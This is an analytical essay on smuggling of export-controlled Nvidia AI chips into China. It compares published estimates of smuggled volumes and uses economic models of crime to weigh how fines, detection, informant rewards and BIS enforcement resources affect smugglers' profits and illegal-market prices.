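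The delay in detection works in the other direction, because investigators have had less time to discover shipments made in late 2025 than those made in early 2024. Epoch AI itself mentions the long gap between the first holds on Company-1's orders and the public charges. More cases from 2025 may well emerge, which could make the detection rate for that year much higher than it was when Epoch AI wrote. None of these objections shows that 25% is wrong, but together they make it hard to justify choosing 25% over 15% or 50%.

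### Counting the sellers

For the resale estimate, Epoch AI adapted a method from Grunewald and Fist that multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist found a similar number in their own search. They assumed the true figure could be half or double that, which gave a range of 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month.

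With 75 vendors, the lowest sales figure implies about 15,000 chips a year and the highest implies 900,000. The geometric mean of the two sales figures is about 1,560 chips per vendor per year, or roughly 117,000 in total. That is fairly close to the published median of 140,000 for 2024, so multiplying the number of vendors by sales per vendor accounts for most of the published estimate.

The range for sales per vendor is the weak part of the estimate. News reports suggested an average of about 200 chips per vendor per year, which is the bottom of the range. Grunewald and Fist extended the range much higher because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the most professional smugglers may avoid journalists. They acknowledge that reporters are also more likely to find large orders, which would mean the typical vendor sells fewer chips than the reports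 suggest. Most of the estimated volume therefore comes from large sellers, of which only a few are known.

Their search of three Chinese websites offers a rough check. They found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual chips on cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applying those averages to every listing gives (57 × 1,200) + (75 × 400), or nearly 100,000 chips. However, some listings are probably fake, and two vendors may advertise the same stock. The vendor model also counts a chip twice if one vendor buys it from another.

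Grunewald and Fist also modelled a second pathway, in which cloud companies abroad order chips in bulk and send some of them to China. They gave only a 20% chance that smugglers used this pathway on a large scale in 2024, in addition to the small vendors. The two largest cases on Epoch AI's list look more like this pathway, so the sellers reporters can find online may not be representative of how the largest quantities are smuggled.

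Epoch AI extended the vendor model to 2025 with a wider range of 20 to 200 vendors, because fewer reports that year gave numbers. It allowed for much larger sellers in the months when the H20 was banned. It also assumed that reporters could find the vendors and brokers who handle about 82% of smuggled chips, and scaled up the total to account for the rest. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

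### Averaging the two results

Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate (530,000) than to the other (700,000) because indictments contain specific quantities. This should put the average below the midpoint of 615,000, but the published median is 660,000.

Part of Epoch AI's 660,000 comes from its averaging method and not from any evidence about chips. Epoch AI averaged the random draws, not the medians, and both sets of draws include some very high values. If two estimates each come out at 100 two times in three and at 1,000 otherwise, the median of each is 100. But five out of nine pairs of draws contain at least one 1,000, so the median of the averages is 550. The effect is much smaller in Epoch AI's case.

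Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval, because a very high draw from one is usually paired with a more ordinary draw from the other. This is justified only to the extent that the estimates' errors are independent. Five cases, totaling roughly 9,000 chips, appear in both of Epoch AI's lists. The more than $1 billion of chips that the Financial Times reported were smuggled in mid-2025 may also include some of the Super Micro servers. This overlap doesn't cause double counting, because Epoch AI averages the two totals rather than adding them. But an error in a shared source pushes both totals in the same direction, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

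### Why the published estimates differ

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that 452,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025. The chip counts below come from Epoch AI's comparison, which also converts Grunewald and Fist's figure into H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% interval, H100-equivalents |
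|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

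Grunewald and Fist's headline figure of 140,000 counts chips smuggled in 2024, while Epoch AI's 660,000 measures smuggled computing power over two years, in H100-equivalents. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's chip count is only about 24% higher. Epoch AI also assumes that about 83% of the chips were from the more powerful H100 and H200 generation, compared with Grunewald and Fist's 67%, so its 2024 estimate is 54% higher in H100-equivalents.

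Most of the difference between Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates comes from 2025. For that year, Epoch AI assumes 30% more chips than ChinaTalk and a larger share from the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Its average chip therefore has about 1.7 times the computing power of an H100, against about 1.4 times for ChinaTalk. For 2024, both use Grunewald and Fist's estimate of 140,000 chips, but ChinaTalk counts each chip as an H100, which gives nearly 40,000 more H100-equivalents than Epoch AI's conversion.

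The overlap between the three estimates is much weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure as its 2024 total and Epoch AI took its vendor numbers and sales ranges from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

A single case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 after the Super Micro charges, although the servers involved had been in the market all along. With a fixed detection rate of 25%, every newly discovered chip adds four to the estimated total. But some of these chips must be ones that the estimate had already counted as undetected. The charges against Greg Lui came six months after Epoch AI's report and concern more than $300 million of hardware, which is about 8,500 chips at the price of the 27 servers in his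 indictment, assuming eight chips in each. Applying the 25% rate to this case would raise the total by 34,000, but a researcher who had expected such cases might raise the detection rate instead and leave the total unchanged.

Earlier forecasts were much too low, if the newer estimates are even roughly right. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) expected smugglers to move about 5,500 chips in 2025 (95% interval 150 to 200,000) if they attempted it on a large scale and the authorities took no new measures against them. Epoch AI's median for that year is 280,000. The $510 million of Super Micro servers alone, moved in roughly three weeks, would contain about 16,000 chips by Epoch AI's conversion, nearly three times the forecast for the whole year. This is a good reason to be wary of expert judgement about this market, including the judgement behind the newer, higher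 estimates.

### A third of China's computing power

Epoch AI says that its 282,000 allegedly smuggled H100-equivalents equal about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made at home. That supply is therefore roughly 1.15 million H100-equivalents. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents gives a total of about 1.8 million, of which a little over a third is smuggled. The smuggled share could be anywhere from 20% to 58% across Epoch AI's interval.

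ChinaTalk's share is lower, mainly because its smuggling estimate is lower. It estimates that China legally imported about 460,000 H100-equivalents and made 904,000, and that another 452,000 were smuggled in. Smuggled chips therefore make up a quarter of the computing power inside the country. ChinaTalk also estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents remotely, in data centres abroad. Including these lowers the smuggled share to 16%.

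Besides this rented capacity, Epoch AI leaves out chips that Chinese companies bought through foreign subsidiaries and kept abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) reports an industry source's guess that there are hundreds of thousands of these chips. ChinaTalk may already count some of them as remote access. Even an accurate count of smuggled chips would therefore miss what may be the larger part of the leakage.

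The smuggled share also depends on whether capacity is measured for training or for running models. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, which matters most for training. China bought about 1.5 million H20s legally, and they count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents even though the H20 is very good at running finished models. In Grunewald and Fist's median estimate, smuggled chips made up 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024 but only 6% of the capacity it acquired for running models.

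### Disputes and newer figures

In October 2026, an Nvidia spokesperson called smuggling "a nonfactor" and put it at less than half of one percent "in recent court cases", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. An Israeli security firm had just reported finding 32 restricted B300 chips in the network of the state-owned China Telecom.

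This figure and Epoch AI's could both be correct. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents are about 3% of the world's stock of AI computing power, but a third of China's. Half of one percent of the world's stock would be about 110,000, which is not an unreasonable total for the cases that have reached a court. But counting only court cases assumes that all smuggling is detected, and a control on China should be judged by the smuggled share of China's computing power. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* has since reported that Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled. Nvidia and its critics now disagree mainly about how many.

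American officials believe that China has already smuggled more than 115,000 restricted chips, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which cites Bloomberg. They have not explained how they reached this minimum, but all the estimates in the table for the period through 2025 are compatible with it. In a scenario for 2026, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, assumed that smugglers would take 4% of planned US chip production, or 276,000 chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). This assumption adds no new evidence about the trade.

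Trade and procurement records show far less smuggling than these estimates. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* mentions an earlier C4ADS search that found $6.48 million of chips in several years of Chinese government records. The group's newer findings bring the total to about $22 million. At the price of the Super Micro servers, 660,000 H100-equivalents would cost nearly $12 billion. A large gap is expected when smugglers mislabel their goods, but it means the estimates depend heavily on indictments, journalism and assumptions.

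The highest figure is from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimated in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. It claimed that the Commerce Department had come to a similar conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this into 1.5 million chips if all were B200s, or 2.1 million if all were H200s. That would be 2 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents, well above the top of Epoch AI's interval.

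SemiAnalysis tracks chip production and destinations, which could be a better method than extrapolating from known cases, but it has not published the number of chips or the mix of chip models. The conversion by Tom's Hardware assumes that the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the chips. If it also includes the rest of the server and the cooling, the number of chips is considerably smaller. The estimate may also cover most of 2026, which Epoch AI did not try to measure.

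## When smuggling pays despite the penalties

People smuggle chips because they expect to make money, even allowing for the risk of arrest. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard way to analyse such a decision in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). He assumed that people commit an offence when it offers more expected utility (roughly, satisfaction) than other uses of their time and money. On this view, criminals have much the same motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. A government can directly change the probability and size of the punishment.

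### A deal with a $53 million margin

A smuggler buys chips for C and hopes to resell them for R. Let p be the probability that the authorities catch the smuggler and take the goods, and F the fine. If the deal succeeds, the smuggler makes R − C. If it fails, the smuggler has spent C, receives nothing and owes F. The average result is therefore:

Expected profit = (1 − p)(R − C) − p(C + F) = R − C − p(R + F)

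Smuggling pays as long as p is below (R − C) ÷ (R + F), the break-even probability.

In one case on Epoch AI's list, a broker resold about 2,000 chips, worth $50 million at the manufacturer's price, for $103 million. If the broker paid the manufacturer's price and had no other costs, the break-even probability with no fine is 53 ÷ 103, or 51%. A $100 million fine, twice the purchase value, lowers it to 53 ÷ 203, or 26%.

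Another broker on the list handled 4,800 chips, which cost $180 million and sold for $230 million. The profit was almost as large, but the break-even probability was much lower, because the broker had to risk far more money to earn it. When the fine is a multiple of the purchase price, only the markup matters:

| Resale price divided by purchase price | Break-even probability, no fine | Break-even probability, fine of twice the purchase price |
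|---|---|---|
| 1.28 (the 4,800 chips) | 22% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 14% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 2.06 (the 2,000 chips) | 51% | 26% |

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 25% of smuggling comes to light, including cases that only reporters discovered. p is lower because it covers only cases in which the authorities also seize the goods and collect the fine. Such fines would be nearly enough to stop the more profitable deal if p were 25%. If the authorities do both in only a third of the cases that come to light, p is about 8%, and the deal still makes an average profit of $36 million.

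### What American law allows

The example uses the maximum civil fine, which BIS's *Penalties* gives as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the dollar figure stayed the same in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented officials from collecting the inflation data needed to adjust it. If BIS used the resale price as the value of the transaction, the maximum would be $206 million and the break-even probability would fall to 17%.

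The U.S. Code's *Penalties* sets the criminal maximum at a $1 million fine per violation and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. A single $1 million fine would barely affect a $50 million deal, lowering the break-even probability from 51.5% to 51%.

Forfeiture matters far more. A person convicted of a criminal violation must also give up the exported goods and the gross proceeds. American officials can rarely recover chips that are already in China, but if they take the $103 million that the buyer paid, the smuggler's loss is the same as the formula gives for someone who lost the goods on the way. If they recover neither, the smuggler loses only F. The break-even probability is then 53% with a $100 million fine, and with a $1 million fine the deal makes money even if conviction is certain.

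### Prison and attitudes to risk

Becker converts a prison sentence into money by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value they place on freedom. The same sentence therefore costs more to someone who could earn more outside. If the owner of the $50 million deal counts the likely sentence as a $20 million loss, the break-even probability falls only from 26% to 24%.

Large schemes need helpers, and prison may deter them at a risk of conviction that the owner would happily accept. Suppose a sales manager receives $1 million for arranging the paperwork, would have to forfeit it if convicted, and would pay $10 million to avoid prison. The manager should refuse if the probability of conviction is above 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%.

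The formula also treats a 10% chance of losing $100 million as no worse than a certain loss of $10 million, but most people would consider it worse. If a smuggler owns $160 million and values money by its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the last, the break-even probability falls from 26% to 17%, because failure would take nearly all of the smuggler's wealth. Someone who enjoys gambling might accept a risk well above 26%.

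### Sellers who never pay the fine

A seller in a country that will not extradite may never pay F or lose the proceeds. The main risk is that officers stop the goods in transit. If they stop 5% of shipments, the average profit on the $50 million deal is nearly $48 million. Uncovering the deal later may not reduce that profit, although BIS can put the seller on the Entity List, which makes the next deal harder.

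A shell company can lose only what it owns. If it faces a $100 million fine but has only $5 million, the effective fine is $5 million and the break-even probability is 49%. Congress could double the maximum fine without changing either figure. The statute also covers anyone who knowingly finances, forwards or sells goods in connection with a violation, so prosecutors can pursue the people behind the shell company. But they first have to find them and prove what they knew.

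### Repeated shipments and late arrests

George Stigler pointed out in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970) that repeating an offence raises the chance of detection. If the chance is p for each offence, the chance of at least one detection in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 5% chance per shipment, a smuggler who makes 20 shipments has a 64% chance of being detected at least once.

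That may still be a good business. If the authorities detect only the last of 20 shipments like the one above, the smuggler has made about $1 billion on the other 19 and loses $150 million on the one they catch. But if the arrest also leads them to the earlier shipments, they may recover the proceeds and impose a fine for each. In that case, the whole series loses money on average once the chance of being caught at least once exceeds 26%, the same threshold as for a single deal. At a 5% chance of detection per shipment, six shipments are enough to exceed it. Tracing the proceeds of earlier shipments can therefore matter more than catching the smuggler a few months sooner.

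Delay weakens the punishment, however. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that Greg Lui's arrest in October 2026 concerned shipments allegedly made in 2023 and 2024. To someone who discounts the future at 15% a year, a punishment three years away counts for a third less, and the break-even probability rises from 26% to 40%. By then, the buyer has had the use of the chips for three years. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, supports extending the limitation period from five years to ten. This would let BIS pursue older shipments but would not recover the chips.

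### Buyers who do not need a profit

A state-backed buyer can simply pay the smuggler to accept more risk. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest resale price at which the smuggler breaks even:

R = (C + pF) ÷ (1 − p)

For the $50 million purchase, a $100 million fine and a 50% chance of punishment raise the price to $200 million, four times what the chips cost. A commercial laboratory would probably look for an alternative. A military laboratory that needs a small number of chips might pay, and a government could also fund its own front companies and refuse to extradite the people who run them. Penalties on smugglers constrain such a buyer mainly by raising the price, which matters little for a purchase of 50 chips.

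### Certainty and severity

Becker argued that catching offenders costs money, while fines cost society almost nothing to impose. If offenders care only about the average loss, a government can therefore halve the probability of punishment, double the fine and get the same deterrence for less money, which would appeal to a small agency. At the extreme, the government would catch almost nobody and impose ruinous fines on the few it caught.

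Stigler objected that very heavy punishments remove the reason to commit a smaller crime instead of a larger one. He wrote that a thief who loses a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. He called the extra penalty for the extra crime marginal deterrence. American export law provides it unevenly. The civil fine and forfeiture grow with the value of the goods, but the $1 million criminal fine and the 20-year maximum prison sentence are the same for a violation involving six chips as for one involving thousands. Stigler also wanted the chance of detection to rise with the size of the offence, so that large crimes don't bring extra profit.

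The evidence also suggests that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity. Becker cites studies by Smigel and Ehrlich that compared American states and found that the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect on the number of felonies than the severity of punishment. In Becker's model, this implies that the offenders liked risk. Later reviews by the criminologist Daniel Nagin also found that certainty was the stronger deterrent.

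Smigel and Ehrlich studied seven felonies, including robbery, burglary and car theft, which are a poor guide to corporate crime. A company that plans a diversion over several months has time to ask lawyers about the maximum penalty, so severity may matter more to it than to a burglar. But a company can also treat a predictable fine as an expense, and the managers who decide may have left before the shareholders pay it.

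Apart from psychology, there is a financial reason to make punishment for chip smuggling more likely rather than more severe. At a 5% chance of punishment, doubling the $100 million fine reduces the expected profit on the $50 million deal by $5 million. Doubling the chance of punishment reduces it by about $10 million, because the smuggler is also twice as likely to lose the $103 million in revenue.

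### The resources behind detection

The agency that has to raise p is small. Jeffrey Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that the BIS enforcement unit he oversees had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal 2026, including 25 enforcement officials overseas. He asked for $301 million and 669 positions in fiscal 2027, with 65 officials overseas. The unit enforces controls on many civilian goods with military uses, not only AI chips.

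BIS agents already carry an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads each, far more than agents at comparable agencies, according to the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). A former senior agent says in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025) that most field offices have 10 to 12 agents. Agents with this workload will presumably favour cases with an American defendant and a clear paper trail, which lowers the chance of punishment for everyone else.

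If p is now 8% and grows in line with the number of positions, the requested increase would raise it to about 18%. That is above the break-even probability for a smuggler who resells at 1.5 times the purchase price, but below it for one who resells at double, even if BIS always collects the maximum fine. However, p may rise by less, because new agents need training and may find that the easiest cases have already been taken. Congress also gave BIS only $235 million of the $303 million it requested in total for fiscal 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

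Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, says in Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. Peters (2026) gives this some support in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, testifying that his unit cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and generated $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But fines are an odd measure of success, because an agency that deterred every violation would collect none.

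### Fines in practice

Penalties have certainly grown. Kessler says that BIS imposed $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, and that by July 2026 its administrative penalties for the year had already reached double the 2025 amount. Much of the money comes from a few cases:

| Company | Penalty | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $252 million | Illegal shipments of chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List |
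| Cadence Design Systems | $95 million | Illegal exports of chip-design software |
| Bosch | $36 million | Diversion of microelectronics and automotive software to a company on the Entity List |
| Exyte Management | $1.5 million | Failure to prevent transfers to listed companies within a country |

None of these cases involved smuggled AI chips, and all four companies were established businesses that BIS could find. They show what can happen to a manufacturer with assets and a reputation, but a broker with a rented office has little reason to think the same would happen to him.

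Applied Materials paid the maximum fine, twice the value of the transactions. BIS imposes less in most settlements, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. Companies that promptly report their own violations can also get a reduction, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). A calculation that uses the maximum fine therefore overstates the deterrent, even for a company able to pay it.

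Peters told Congress that the current financial penalties are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He compared the basic civil maximum of about $374,000 with the $1.2 million per transaction that the law on arms exports allows. On his figures, the arms-export maximum is higher only for transactions worth less than $600,000, because the existing maximum can rise to twice a transaction's value. For the $50 million purchase, the existing maximum is more than 80 times the arms-export figure, and the harder task is finding a defendant who can pay it.

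Prison is the larger threat to individuals. Lui faces up to 20 years if convicted on every count, and Ting-Wei Sun, who pleaded guilty in the Super Micro case, is awaiting sentencing. Judges can impose much less than the maximum, so future smugglers will learn more about their risk from actual sentences than from the statutory limit.

### Liability for manufacturers and distributors

Suppliers are easier to deter than smugglers because they earn less on each sale. Suppose a server builder would make a 10% profit, or $5 million, on a $50 million order that it knows is going to China, and could face a civil fine of $100 million. Even if it keeps the customer's payment, it can expect to lose money on the sale once the chance of punishment exceeds 5%. For the smuggler who buys the same servers, that threshold is 26%.

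BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars it from taking part in trade covered by the regulations. For a manufacturer with customers worldwide, this could cost far more than a fine.

The knowledge standard makes these penalties harder to impose on a supplier that accepted a plausible lie. Congress could make suppliers liable for any chip that ends up in China, regardless of what they knew. Suppliers would then check their customers much more carefully, but they would probably also refuse honest customers in Malaysia or Thailand whose backgrounds are hard to verify. Stigler counted costs to innocent parties as part of the cost of enforcement, and warned that agencies tend to ignore them.

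Cases against manufacturers can be slow. In February 2026, Bill Huizenga complained in *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* that Congress was still waiting to learn what penalty TSMC would face for what he called the worst export-control violation in American history.

### Paying informants

Warehouse workers, accountants and sales staff often know about a diversion long before any official does. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay them to report it. According to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, the House version offers 10% to 30% of the fine when original information leads BIS to collect more than $1 million. People who are not US citizens could also claim, which matters because so much of the evidence is in Southeast Asia. Employees would be legally protected against retaliation.

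On a $100 million fine, the reward would be between $10 million and $30 million, more than most warehouse managers could expect to earn by keeping quiet. Stigler's formula for repeated offences also applies to accomplices. If ten people know about a scheme and each independently has a 3% chance of reporting it, there is a 26% chance that at least one will, which is about the break-even probability for the $50 million deal. Smugglers could respond by telling fewer people or paying them more, but either would make large schemes harder to run.

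The bill's sponsors modelled it on a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. That programme has helped to generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade, according to *Issue Brief*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. But securities cases often involve companies with money. The bill would give informants a share of what BIS collects, so one who exposes an empty shell company may earn nothing. The scheme would therefore work best against insiders at solvent manufacturers and distributors.

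The Senate unanimously passed its version of the informant bill in May 2026, according to Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The House version had left committee in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). After the Nvidia scandal in November, lawmakers pushed to include three other chip bills in the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) does not list the informant bill among them.

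### Do the prosecutions deter anyone?

Kessler argues that enforcement has changed behaviour. Many companies used to treat export controls as a cost of doing business, he says, but "all of that has changed dramatically". He cites the rise in penalties and the number of major cases. Epoch AI also thinks that the recent disruption of several large operations may have reduced diversion. An indictment can reduce diversion even before a trial, because it removes experienced brokers and makes their former partners wonder who is talking to prosecutors.

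Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, instead sees the cases as a sign of how widespread smuggling has become. In CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), he notes that prosecutors had charged six men within three weeks. Peters's testimony partly supports him, since Peters said that violators exploit the limited number of agents by diverting more and using more complex networks.

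The number of prosecutions cannot settle the disagreement, because it would rise if smuggling grew or if investigators got better at finding it. Stigler similarly complained that the Federal Trade Commission reported how many factories it had inspected and cases it had settled but had no way to tell whether that was the right amount of enforcement.

Epoch AI estimates that smuggling increased between 2024 and 2025, but most of the major prosecutions became public only in late 2025 or 2026, so smugglers could not yet have responded to them. A fair test of deterrence would compare shipments before and after the charges, while allowing for changes in the rules and in China's demand. It would also count failed attempts, since a smuggler who tries and fails has not been deterred.

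The break-even figures suggest the effect is probably uneven. A sales manager in California or Taiwan has a salary and a house to lose and could realistically be arrested, so he or she may now refuse a job that looked safe in 2024. The owner of a new shell company in a country that does not extradite faces much the same risk as before. But if the allegations in the Super Micro and Keelung cases are right, insiders at established firms helped divert some of the largest and most advanced consignments, and deterring even a few such people could keep a lot of computing power out of China.

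## How tighter controls change prices and sales in the illegal market

If the police arrest one smuggler, his customers still want chips, and another smuggler may supply them at a higher price. Tighter enforcement therefore reduces smuggling partly by stopping sellers and partly by raising the price buyers pay. The break-even calculations for a single smuggler do not account for buyers.

### The price at which smugglers break even

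Suppose that many smugglers can get chips at the same cost and face the same risks. If the trade pays better than other work, new smugglers enter and undercut the existing ones. If it pays worse, some of them leave. The price settles where expected profit is zero, which is also the lowest price that a single smuggler would accept:

Price = (C + pF) ÷ (1 − p)

As before, C is the purchase price, F the fine, and p the chance of losing the goods and paying the fine. With C = 1, p = 25% and a fine of twice the purchase price (F = 2), the illegal price is 2.0. If the authorities seize one chip in four, smugglers who buy four chips pay 4 for them and 2 in fines. They must then sell the remaining three for 2 each to cover their costs.

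This price is close to the markups of 1.5 to 2 times that Epoch AI reports, but the match is weak evidence because 25% is Epoch AI's estimate of the share of smuggling that becomes known, and p is probably lower. If p is 8%, the formula gives a price of 1.26.

*The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006), a theoretical paper that uses drugs as its main example, includes a cost that could explain the difference. It adds to C what the seller spends on avoiding detection and on working without courts or efficient transport. At p = 8%, this spending would have to equal 22% of the purchase price to produce a markup of 1.5, and 68% to produce a markup of 2. Front companies, brokers and detours through third countries could plausibly cost that much. But part of the markup may be profit, because few people know how to move thousands of servers without attracting attention.

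Competition also changes the effect of a heavier fine. For one smuggler with a fixed resale price, a larger fine reduces expected profit. If the fine doubles for everybody, some smugglers leave and the price in the example rises from 2.0 to 2.67, which brings expected profit back to zero and passes the cost of the fine on to buyers. Becker and colleagues point out that sellers who escape punishment then do better. In the example, their profit per chip rises from 1.0 to 1.67. A few conspicuously rich smugglers therefore do not show that a crackdown has failed. The crackdown works if buyers take fewer chips at the higher price.

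### What buyers do when the price rises

Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1%. Demand is inelastic if the quantity falls by less than 1%, and elastic if it falls by more. Becker and colleagues show that enforcement raises the price and lowers the quantity in both cases, but that total spending on the illegal good rises when demand is inelastic. For small changes:

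Percentage change in spending = (1 + elasticity) × percentage change in price

This approximation is not accurate for a price increase as large as a doubling, so the table is based on the assumption that the elasticity stays constant throughout the increase.

| Elasticity | Quantity if the price doubles | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Falls by 29% | Rises by 41% |
| −1 | Falls by 50% | Unchanged |
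| −1.5 | Falls by 65% | Falls by 29% |

When smugglers make no profit on average, all of the buyers' spending goes to cover the costs of smuggling. If the elasticity of demand is −0.5, a crackdown makes buyers spend more in total, so more resources go into smuggling even though fewer chips arrive. Becker and colleagues use this to explain how drug traffickers can afford to corrupt officials. Chip smugglers with more revenue could pay more insiders like those prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case.

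A ban may also reduce a manufacturer's sales only slightly, because smugglers buy extra chips to make up for seized ones. Suppose Chinese buyers would take 100 chips at the legal price, and a ban doubles the price. At a price elasticity of demand of −0.5, they would take only 71. If the authorities seize a quarter of all shipments, smugglers have to buy 94 chips to deliver those 71. The manufacturer's sales then fall by 6%, even though 29% fewer chips reach China.

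Becker and colleagues conclude that, with an elasticity of −0.5, a war on drugs is worth fighting only if the harm that drugs do to others is more than twice their value to users. This doesn't carry over well to export controls, because their calculation counts users' benefits and traffickers' costs as part of social welfare. The American government has no reason to count a Chinese laboratory's benefit from a chip, and it may welcome the laboratory paying double. The fall in quantity matters most to the government, and the rise in spending is a problem mainly because of what smugglers can do with the money.

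### Chinese chips and rented chips as substitutes

Most estimates of the price elasticity of demand for drugs are around −0.5, though Becker and colleagues call them unreliable. There seems to be no comparable estimate for smuggled chips, so which row of the table applies has to be judged from who the buyers are and what else they could use.

A laboratory that spends a fixed budget on chips has a price elasticity of −1, because it buys half as many when the price doubles. A military laboratory that needs only a few chips has an elasticity close to zero. A company in China that rents out chips by the hour can't pay more for them than its customers' fees will cover, so it may stop buying altogether above a certain price, which makes its demand elastic.

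Chinese-made chips are the obvious substitute, but people disagree about how good they are. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, wrote in a July 2025 letter that even Nvidia's weakened H20 was significantly better than anything Chinese firms could make. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports the letter and adds that Chinese companies prefer to work with Nvidia's software. It also gives a forecast that Huawei's manufacturing partner would make only 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2025, compared with more than 14 million AI processors that American companies planned to install.

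That forecast is weak because it assumes that output stayed at the previous year's level. ChinaTalk estimates that China had made 904,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which suggests a larger supply. But according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025), the available evidence suggests that Taiwan and South Korea, rather than China, produced Huawei's flagship chip. If so, tighter control of foreign factories would shrink the supply of this substitute too.

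In a policy brief, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) also considers the H200 far more advanced than any Chinese competitor. Moolenaar and the foundation both want strict controls, and a large Chinese lag supports their case. Jensen Huang, who wanted to sell more chips, called the controls a failure that had fuelled Huawei's rise, according to Hawkins (2025) in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*.

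Buyers' behaviour is perhaps better evidence than either side's statements. Someone who pays double for a smuggled Nvidia chip evidently doesn't think a Huawei chip is nearly as good. But such purchases are evidence only about the customers who stayed. Those who switched to Huawei when the price rose no longer appear in the illegal market, and their number determines the elasticity.

Rented capacity abroad has been a much closer substitute, since the customer uses the same Nvidia chips and doesn't have to move them across a border. The November 2026 rule restricts these rentals. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. If he is right, Chinese companies have no equally good alternative ready, and some of their demand may move to smugglers. That demand will also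 be less elastic than before, because these buyers have fewer alternatives.

Demand also becomes more elastic over time, because rewriting software for Huawei's chips takes months and building factories takes years. A reasonable guess is that demand from companies training large models is inelastic for the first year or so after a control tightens, and may become elastic later if Chinese chips improve. Early results could then make enforcement look less effective than it turns out to be.

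### The H20 ban of 2025

A government can also enlarge the illegal market by taking a legal product off the market, even if smugglers' costs don't change. Some buyers who were content with it start looking for a smuggled one. If smugglers can expand without higher costs, they sell more at the same price. If experienced smugglers are scarce, the price rises as well, at least until others learn the trade.

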